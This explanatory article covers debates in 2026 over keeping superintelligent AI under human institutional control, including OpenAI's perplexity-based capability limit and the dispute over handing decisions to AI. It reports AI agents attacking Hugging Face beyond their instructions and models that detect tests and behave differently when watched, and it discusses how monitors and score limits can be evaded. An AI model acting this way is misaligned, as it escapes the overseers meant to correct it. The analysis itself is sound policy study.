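# Human institutional control of superintelligent AI, and whether powerful actors would comply

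## What the call asks for and what the objection denies

Human institutional control of superintelligent AI is the principle that people should keep the final say, through governments, courts, company boards and international bodies, over AI systems that far surpass human ability. The heads of several large AI companies publicly endorsed it in the autumn of 2026. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, wrote on 13 September that AI was not worth pursuing if it was "not helping humanity and under human control". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in early November that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", as The Tribune reported. Later that month Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a bad idea", in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted on thezvi.

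Sceptics doubt that rival companies, foreign governments and private users will obey such institutions, and some doubt that the AI systems will. They rarely object to the aim itself.

### Which people, which institution, which decisions

"Under human control" could describe very different arrangements, including control by a dictator or a chief executive. Altman evidently sees this problem. In a September statement, which The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarised, he warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person or company could use a very powerful AI, still under human control, to impose a worldview on everyone else.

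Amodei narrows the phrase by asking for legitimate democratic processes. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he wants decisions about AI autonomy spread across governments, society, companies and individuals, depending on the application. Mowshowitz finds this consistent with all of Amodei's other public statements but wonders what it would mean in practice.

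Nadella wrote in his post that a handful of entities must not control AI governance, and that countries, academia and other fields need broad representation in it, according to The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026). He welcomed "deliberate pacing", meaning slower development so that safety work keeps up, and backed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. He also said Microsoft would publish a code of conduct for its own models the next day and invite public comment. But he wanted open-source models to thrive alongside closed ones, and he wanted every organisation to be able to build its knowledge into models it controls. Here "control" means a customer's independence from its supplier, not humanity's control over AI. The two can conflict, because each additional organisation with its own powerful model is one more actor that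 an institution has to oversee.

The range of decisions is just as open. An institution might rule on whether a company may train or release a system, what customers may do with it, or when someone must switch it off. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it will stay under human control, and OpenAI has since proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed people. Amodei is mainly concerned with political decisions, which he treats separately from driving a car or designing a drug.

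### Terms

Superintelligence, as used here, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described it more loosely, as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Neither description of superintelligence provides a way to measure it, which a law needs. At the time, OpenAI suggested regulating any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, and leaving smaller projects alone.

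A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Journalists often call these companies "frontier labs", as in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The group changes as companies catch up or fall behind, so a rule that applied only to the current leaders would miss any company that later joined them.

A human-directed institution is a government, court, regulator, company board or international body in which people answerable to other people make the decisions. Having a human sign off on decisions is not enough. Sridharan, a corporate adviser, argued in *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* (The Indian Express) that someone who cannot follow a system's reasoning, test its conclusions or intervene in time may be legally responsible while controlling very little.

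Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. People control a system if they can correct or stop it even when its aims have gone wrong. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* lists alignment and control as separate conditions for powerful systems. People need to correct or stop an aligned system less often, but a system perfectly aligned with one company's wishes could still be outside the control of any public body.

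### The line of authority

The line of authority over an AI system runs from the public to institutions, then to developers, and then to the system itself. The public gives institutions their mandate, for instance by electing a legislature. Institutions direct developers through statutes, licences, contracts and export controls. Developers direct AI systems through training, written instructions and limits on what the systems can access, and as a last resort by switching them off.

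Suppose a law forbids any company to train a model beyond a measured level of ability until it has stronger safeguards in place. Voters elect the legislators who pass the law, a regulator notifies the company, the board instructs its engineers, and the engineers set up the training run to comply. Information also has to travel back. The engineers need to see what the model is doing, and the regulator needs to learn what they saw.

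The real arrangement is less orderly. No higher body can reliably command sovereign states. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer can no longer control it. Institutions directed by humans can also give conflicting orders. If a defence ministry and a company's board, both made up of accountable people, disagree about how soldiers may use a model, the principle of human control does not determine which should prevail.

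### Four ways an order can fail

"They will not obey" bundles together four claims, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

One is that the institution has no authority over the actor. A regulator in Washington cannot command a laboratory in Beijing. OpenAI's leaders made much the same point in 2023. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote, in a post quoted at length in *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop* (Cuthbertson, 2023), that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year while the number of builders grows. Stopping it would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime", and they were not sure even that would work. They were writing about prevention, which is harder than supervising the projects that go ahead, but supervision still requires knowing where the projects are.

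An actor within an institution's reach may gain by disobeying. Sridharan asks what incentive a nation has to restrain a technology that promises extraordinary wealth and power when its greatest fear is that another nation will move faster. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, similarly cites the industry's competing incentives as a reason to doubt that companies will slow down. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, biologists at the Asilomar conference of 1975 did much to keep early DNA research from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks, but commercial rivals rarely hold back. The article gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people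 died as a result.

Aviation, however, is an awkward example for the sceptics, because airlines compete hard and still follow costly safety rules. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told the Los Angeles Times that society judges airlines on punctuality and safety, and does not tolerate crashes. Boeing's conduct shows that self-regulation is weak, but it does not show that all regulation is futile.

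Disobedience may also go undetected. Verification, or checking that an actor complies without relying on its word, is difficult inside one company and harder between hostile countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls it a serious challenge in any agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI was more hopeful in its 2023 post because an inspectorate could track computing power and energy use. Such tracking would help with a large training run in a known data centre, but would do little about a small group running a copied model.

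The remaining claim is that developers may want to comply but be unable to make their own systems obey. Amodei's example is a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that nobody had assigned them as a target. A regulator's order would have failed even if the regulator had had full authority over OpenAI and OpenAI had wanted to comply.

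Economists who study law enforcement would put the first three claims into one inequality. An actor that weighs only its own interest disobeys when

G > p × S

where G is what it gains by disobeying, p is the probability that the institution detects it, and S is the penalty the institution can impose. If p is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain. An institution without authority has S = 0, so any gain at all is enough. Weak verification pushes p towards zero, and a race for a decisive technology makes G very large. A system that its own developer cannot steer falls outside the inequality, since the developer has already decided to comply. The inequality also omits conviction, reputation and the expectation that others will reciprocate, which are reasons why people keep many rules that nobody polices. How much those reasons weigh when the stakes are this high is a matter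 for evidence.

| How the order fails | Cases that test the claim |
|---|---|
| The institution has no authority over the actor | Anthropic's refusal of terms set by the Pentagon; limits on rival states; published models that no institution can recall |
| The actor gains by disobeying | AI companies' own safety rules under competition; the voluntary White House accord beside the binding European AI Act; limits on rival states |
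| Disobedience goes undetected | Inspection between rival states; altered copies of published models |
| The developer cannot make its system obey | AI agents that went beyond their instructions |

The disputes over OpenAI's proposed limit and over handing decisions to AI belong to a different group, which concerns what people would be complying with.

Control can also fail because nobody gives the order. Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects this. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it too. He concludes that a slowdown "ain't happening". Amodei worries instead that political institutions move too slowly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who needs a whole day to say hello.

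### Feasibility and the least cautious actor

Even if all four claims were true, it would not follow that humans ought to give up control. A person can consistently hold that every state ought to renounce torture and predict that some will not. The sceptics dispute a second premise, which the call needs if it is to serve as a policy, that institutions can bring such control about.

Philosophers hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and this principle would connect the call and the objection. It helps the sceptics only if control is impossible, and most of them argue only that it is difficult. Even if control were proved impossible, people would still have to decide what to do next. Mowshowitz, who thinks that no company has a workable plan for staying in charge, concludes that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building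 superintelligent AI in the first place. But a ban on building it would need the same actors to comply, so the objection applies fully to his preferred answer too.

The more damaging part of the objection concerns partial compliance. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one, and an institution orders both to take steps that would delay each by a year. If only the careful developer obeys, the careless one ends up six months ahead. An order that only half the field obeys can therefore leave the world worse off than no order. Amodei (2026) accepts a version of this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

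Whether the argument holds depends on the size of the careful developer's lead. If it had been two years ahead, it could have obeyed alone and kept half that lead. Romero, though pessimistic about governments, thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for the West to lose its position by slowing down. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Mowshowitz raises a different difficulty in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that when Anthropic races to set a good example from the front, it induces others to race too. If he is right, the careless rival's speed is partly a result of the careful developer's efforts to stay ahead, and treating that speed as fixed overstates the case against restraint. None of these writers measures the effect, and the size of the lead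 is disputed.

### "Will not obey" and "need not obey"

The discussion so far has been about prediction, but some critics argue that the people issuing the call have no right to be obeyed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who should set the pace of AI development and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but he questions Amodei's standing because Amodei's company is, in Karpf's view, currently winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has conceded part of this. tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju* reports that when he was asked on American television in 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered that no one had. He also said that he was uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions.

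The Chinese response is largely an argument about fairness. Romero quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the slowdown proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on whether China would accept the limits.

Inspections and penalties address an actor that would cheat, while the broad representation that Nadella asks for addresses one that had no voice in making the rule, and neither remedy solves the other problem. The two kinds of actor are hard to tell apart from outside, because one that profits from disobedience has good reason to describe its refusal as principled. One useful sign that a refusal is principled is whether the actor names another authority whose rules it would accept. Altman has said that he would welcome a federal framework of safety standards, and Amodei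 has asked for legislation, so each has named one, though neither has yet had to make a serious sacrifice to obey it.

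## OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Such a rule would be specific enough for developers to keep or break, whereas a general call for human control commits them to very little. The proposal does not yet specify a number. OpenAI favours basing the limit on a score of how well a model predicts text, though its chief scientist concedes that this score has several weaknesses.

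### From a slower pace to a ceiling

Altman took eleven weeks to reach this position. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) dates his "Team Humanity" posts to 14 September. At that point he wanted AI progress to be slower than it could be, but did not want it to stop. He said that companies' earlier safety frameworks dealt mostly with releasing finished models, and that attention now had to move to models still in development. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it expected to make a model much more capable. Altman saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting such work. He wanted governments' help mainly with international coordination.

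Nine days later, Altman went further, telling governments at the UN Security Council that developers should train only what they can keep under human control and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, a ban on any catastrophic risk would rule out almost any frontier training run, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. Requiring a "strong case" for control is a looser test, but someone has to decide how strong the case must be.

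Altman wanted common standards for making that judgement. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, the standards would measure capabilities, assess risks and determine whether safeguards were adequate. They would also let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, and each government would choose how to write them into its own law. He said governments accountable to their people had to shape the most important decisions, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). But President Trump had told the UN a day earlier that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, so the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI had already turned down part of Altman's proposal. ABC News also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for pacing.

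In September, Altman had wanted the speed of AI progress to depend on safety work. Early in November, he wrote that human control of the future "should ultimately constrain AI progress", The Tribune reported. His post opposed leaving people only the tasks that AI systems consider worth rewarding. He was now also prepared to limit how far AI progresses so that people stay in control, but he had no way of saying how much progress would be too much. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way to do so on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Altman and Brockman took it up eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

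### The two principles

Altman and Brockman first propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. For example, such an AI might recommend rebuilding a country's electricity grid to a design that no engineer can evaluate. The design might be excellent, but officials could only guess at that, so their approval would no longer work as a check. The limits could rise as people's abilities and their confidence in safety techniques grow.

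Their second principle is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The developer would train up to a threshold, which is a measured level of ability, and then stop until it had shown that the safeguards for reaching the next one were in place.

If the limit rises whenever confidence in the safeguards does, a developer with good enough safeguards always gets a higher limit, and the first principle adds nothing to the second. The first principle matters only if society may refuse to raise the limit even when the safeguards work. Altman seems to intend this. In his post on X, which NDTV Profit (2026) reproduced, he expected monitoring and alignment to hold back progress in the immediate term, but thought society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming. On that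 view, only the second principle would restrain developers for now.

Altman and Brockman want the conditions for passing the first threshold to concern monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. They say this is because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Pachocki expects this trend to continue as current methods of auditing alignment become less reliable and models get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them.

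A good reason to put monitoring ahead of other safeguards is that a model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards. A developer that cannot monitor its model therefore cannot trust much of its other safety evidence or give a regulator reliable information. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are tools that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He does not say how well the successor would have to work.

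### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

N is the number of tokens in the test text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second given the first, and so on. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, each term is ln(1/4), or −1.386. The average, with its sign reversed, is 1.386, and the exponential of that is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If every probability is 1/2 instead, the perplexity is 2, so a lower score means better prediction.

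Probabilities vary from token to token, and the formula takes their geometric mean. A model that gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the product is 1/16, whose square root is 1/4. Low probabilities therefore count heavily. A correct token that the model gave a probability of 1/1000 adds about ten times as much to the sum as one it gave 1/2.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. The table converts the figures in Pachocki's essay, assuming OpenAI uses the customary natural logarithms.

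| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A model he does not name | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
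| Range in which he expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki's case for the measure depends on his view that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text, produces the model's intelligence, which he had earlier called "an alien mind". He thinks later techniques draw out abilities the model already has, so progress in pretraining should remain a useful measure when other tests do not. By GPT-4, developers had largely exhausted the benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of today's benchmarks would make little sense for those older models.

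Pachocki also worries about AI systems doing research on pretraining. Mathematicians at OpenAI watched a single model resolve one long-standing question after another, and he thinks pretraining discoveries could come in a similar rush as early as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he thinks that work probably wouldn't advance fast enough to keep up. He attributes most of the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

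A threshold set in computing power, which OpenAI named in 2023 as one possible trigger for international inspection, would miss improvements from discoveries about training, which let a developer get a better model from the same hardware. Perplexity does reflect these improvements. For that reason, a commentator known as Tenobrus, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR and was writing in a personal capacity, called it a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone. Mowshowitz quotes him in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Engineers can also measure perplexity repeatedly during a training run, so a developer could in principle stop at an agreed value before it had a finished model.

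### How far the score can be trusted

The figures in the table come from predicting OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. The same models would score differently on other text, such as poetry. Pachocki acknowledges in a footnote that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

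That footnote also suggests how a developer might evade a limit. Researchers have always wanted this number to go down, but a limit would give a developer a reason to report a higher one. The developer could leave certain kinds of code out of pretraining so that the model scores badly on the test, then teach it the missing material. An inspector could respond by testing on several kinds of text and keeping them secret, but the companies would then have to trust whoever chose the texts.

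The score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a short phrase equally well, each giving it a total probability of 1/16. If one model's tokenizer cuts the phrase into two tokens, the typical probability per token is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. If the other's cuts it into four, the typical probability is 1/2 and the perplexity is 2. An inspector who compared only the scores would think the second model was much better. Mint's *Explained* therefore restricts comparisons to models with the same dataset and tokenization. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own record, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published curve does not correct for the change.

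A known remedy is bits per byte, which divides the model's total surprise at a text by the text's length in bytes. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies may need to report it. Both models in the example would get the same score, because neither the total probability nor the length in bytes depends on where the text is cut. Companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

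The measure's failure to capture gains from later training is harder to fix. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz finds little difference on OpenAI's own graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's score, they could have made most of that progress without breaking the agreement.

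A regulator cares about what a model can do when people use it, even if, as Pachocki could answer, GPT-4 already had the ability to reason and later training only brought it out. By his own account, nobody knows in advance what a given score will make possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, says that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Mowshowitz adds that the score and the mathematical results may have improved together only because everything about AI was improving. Altman and Brockman allow for some of this by proposing to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations". Those evaluations would have to detect whatever later training adds, and developers would have to agree on them too.

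Measuring the score precisely enough to enforce a limit would also be difficult. GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems differ by only about ten percentage points in the typical probability. Text is never perfectly predictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is. Pachocki expects the score to improve more slowly as models approach that minimum, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. A limit would therefore depend on ever smaller differences where an error would be most dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

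### Smarter than which people, at what

A limit "relative to people" needs a human baseline, and perplexity does not provide a useful one. Earlier studies found that language models predict the next token better than people do. AI passed the human level on this measure before anyone thought it superintelligent, and any threshold developers might now adopt would be far beyond the human score. People can write novels and run hospitals without being especially good at predicting the next token.

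The size of the gap also has no definite meaning. Halving a model's perplexity does not make it twice as intelligent, and there is no way to convert a score of 0.70 into a statement such as "as far above a good scientist as a good scientist is above a student". Developers could agree to stop at 0.70, and an inspector could in principle check that they had, but the public could not tell from the score alone how far above people the system was. That would require other tests that compare models with people at particular tasks.

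The human side of the comparison can also change, and Altman and Brockman would raise the limits as human capabilities grow. The proposal does not specify whether the people in the comparison may use AI tools, which already let people do things they could not do without them. If they may, every improvement in AI raises the limit on AI; otherwise, the limit may stay the same while people become better able to check what a system does.

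Monitorability comes closer to what Altman and Brockman seem to want, because it depends on both the system and the people watching it. Inspectors could plant faults in a model's work and count how many the overseers catch, with or without tools. A falling rate would show that the overseers were becoming less able to check the model's work, whatever its perplexity. However, the test would measure only how well overseers find the faults that inspectors thought of planting.

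### Setting the limit and dealing with a breach

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers observe it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. A week earlier, Pachocki had also set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and his window of 0.68 to 0.70 is only a forecast of where new abilities will appear. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

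OpenAI's leaders have given different answers about who should set the limit. Altman and Brockman write that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society has no body that sets such limits. At the Security Council, Altman pointed to accountable governments. Pachocki asks for an industry standard, which developers would write for themselves. This matters for institutional control because companies could agree on a standard without an order from any public institution, and could loosen it the same way. Such an agreement may also conflict with competition law, which restricts what rivals can agree to produce. Altman said in September that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption, but he was talking about giving the public confidence in their safety work, which is a smaller step than jointly limiting their products.

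Someone would also have to interpret the standards, and Altman and Brockman say that this will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". A developer that wants to continue has an interest in judging its safeguards sufficient, and a rival has an interest in judging them insufficient, so neither is a suitable judge. OpenAI's 2023 proposal at least assigned such work to an international authority with the power to inspect.

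An outside examiner would need access to the model as well as the authority to check its score. Only the developer knows the perplexity of a model it has not released, and the dangerous period may come before release. The examiner would have to run the model on text the developer had never seen, and would need some assurance that the developer was not training a better model elsewhere.

If an agreement has no outside enforcer, the only obvious penalty for breaking it is that the other parties stop observing it too. That may deter a company that values the limit, but not one that would rather have no limit, because the penalty would give it what it wanted. The proposal doesn't specify a penalty to weigh against the gain from passing a threshold first, which could be enormous.

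### What rivals have done so far

OpenAI's leaders complain that they are making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They cite the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If the complaint is sincere, OpenAI would accept restraint provided others did, and information about their practices could help it do so. But a company that intended to exploit its rivals' restraint would also ask them to disclose their progress.

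Publishing the perplexity figures is some evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Microsoft voluntarily responded in kind within days. With OpenAI's permission, Suleyman reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. This showed that a comparison between companies is technically possible, although Suleyman himself calls Microsoft's access to the test text a special case. Responding also required little of Microsoft, which gave up no training run and got to show that its model was close to a well-known OpenAI model.

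Other commentators welcomed the disclosure but were more reserved about the measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Mowshowitz would be content at first with each company's scores for its own successive models, even if they couldn't be compared across companies, since the direction and speed of change matter most. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy. A model can learn to predict false statements as readily as true ones if its training text contains both.

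Anthropic is the most important company missing. Mowshowitz says that it has said it prefers to test capabilities directly but has not named a concrete alternative metric. He also suggests that it may be silent about its scores because it recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December, during which American securities law makes new disclosures risky. Its silence before that date is therefore weak evidence of refusal.

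Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI on the day that Altman and Brockman published their post. A statute could combine the two ideas by setting capability thresholds and having independent testers check them. OpenAI would then know what standards its American competitors had to meet, but it would still have to guess what developers were doing in countries where the statute did not apply.

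## The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Even if every developer respected a limit on AI's abilities and every system followed its instructions, people could still lose control by letting AI systems take over the decisions that govern society, either deliberately or without ever deciding to. Critics call this a handover. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, thinks that many people in the industry expect it but seldom admit it. The question became a public dispute in November 2026, when Axios, an American news outlet, reported that many people at Anthropic favoured giving up some control, and Dario Amodei angrily denied wanting this.

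### How owners might let go

Ball made his case in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October and then in an OpenAI essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which he presents as his own view and not the company's. He says the technology industry has many visions of future machines but no positive vision of future institutions. The institutional future he hears about most often, usually in whispers, is one in which people no longer run things.

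His argument starts with a company that needs almost no human labour. AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and make its products, all better than competitors whose staff use AI. Anyone who insists on approving decisions only slows the company down. If two freight companies are equally good, but one quotes a price at once and the other makes customers wait a day for a manager's approval, customers will choose the faster one. The slower company's owners will then have a strong reason to stop requiring the manager's approval.

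If this happens throughout the economy, Ball argues, competition leads people to give up their dominant role in commerce, and markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. He doesn't claim to know what would follow, but in every outcome he describes, people no longer direct world affairs. They might live very well on the wealth the machines produced, a few might hold enormous power over everyone else, or nobody might have much influence.

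The owners in this story break no rules, so humans could lose control even if a regulator inspected every company and found no violations. Better inspections and heavier penalties would not help unless a law first prohibited what the owners were doing.

Markets could still serve people even if companies had no human managers. Shareholders in large companies have left most decisions to professional managers for more than a century, and they still collect the dividends and spend them on what they want. An AI-run company could work the same way as long as its owners could tell whether the AI was serving them and could replace it if it wasn't. Shareholders who distrust a chief executive can hire another and ask an auditor to explain the accounts. Owners would have much less power to correct an AI-run company if only another AI could run it or make sense of its accounts.

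Ball worries about governments as well as companies. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argued in August that political power has always depended on the cooperation of large numbers of people. Rulers needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state and workers to pay taxes. A government with autonomous weapons, an automated bureaucracy and revenue from data centres would need far fewer of these people, so citizens could lose their bargaining power even if they could still vote. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written guarantees that are not enough by themselves to prevent tyranny.

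The same post lists principles for his team's work. Human political, social and economic institutions should remain primary in world affairs, even if they have to change in ways that would seem alien today. Individuals should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if this somewhat reduces security and economic growth, and collective action should be as narrow and modest as possible. AI actions with high stakes for bystanders' safety or property must be traceable to a responsible person or to an organisation that people control.

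Tracing actions in this way would give an injured bystander someone to sue, but it would not keep people in charge. The owner of an AI-run freight company could accept responsibility for everything the company did and still leave every decision to the AI. Liability would lead the owner to take part in decisions again only if the expected damages exceeded what the company gained by running without supervision.

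### Incentives or direct regulation

The lecture went further than the August principles, according to a hostile review in The Harvard Salient, a student magazine. The reviewer reports that Ball wanted the industry to stop creating the kinds of AI that could cause the most serious problems, and that he was prepared to give up some classically liberal principles by restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. Such measures would be hard to reconcile with his August principle that law should, where possible, empower individuals and small organisations instead of centralising power. Ball acknowledged in August that his principles were in some tension with one another.

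According to the reviewer, he would pursue these restrictions through incentives and agreements between government and industry, because direct regulation might drive development "underground" as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. The reviewer objects that the public would end up paying a monopoly to behave well.

Dean Ball does not reject regulation in general. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed an extraordinary ability to hack computer systems, he wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that markets and liability often deal badly with catastrophic risks and that such risks often need deliberate regulation. He also feared that panicking policymakers would regulate more strictly than necessary. However, in an interview with Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". A handover of decisions to AI would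 probably be gradual, with no single disaster for government to react to.

The comparison with drugs is more convincing for AI development than for how companies make decisions. A small group might develop a system in secret, but a freight company large enough to matter needs customers, bank accounts and vehicles, and would struggle to hide from a regulator who wanted to know who ran it.

Incentives also become expensive in the situation Ball describes. Suppose a company saves $5 on every $100 of costs by letting AI act alone. A subsidy for keeping people in charge must be worth at least $5 to change the owners' minds, and the government must pay it to every company that qualifies. If better AI raises the saving to $20, the subsidy must rise with it. A tax on unsupervised operation would avoid the expense, but it would need inspectors, as a direct rule would.

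### The Axios report and Amodei's reply

In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that support for surrendering some decision-making power to superintelligent systems was common inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. She does not name these people or say how many employees hold the view.

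Supporters of handing decisions to AI compare it to self-driving cars. They say people ought to drive far less once statistics show that automated cars are safer than human drivers. Likewise, they argue, if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so would be irrational or even unethical.

Mills also cites a slide from several years ago that surfaced in a lawsuit and contained the words "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. In the longer excerpt it published, the words appear in brackets in a question about the company's vision for a better world in 5, 10 or 15 years. They may have been a joke or a prompt for discussion, and they are weak evidence of what Anthropic wants now.

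Amodei's public remarks are better evidence because he made them under his own name. He told the *New York Times* in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend, though society would need time to adapt. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists, and he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills also reports that Amodei expects people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Some of these remarks are forecasts and others are recommendations, but he does not propose in any of them that AI should govern a country.

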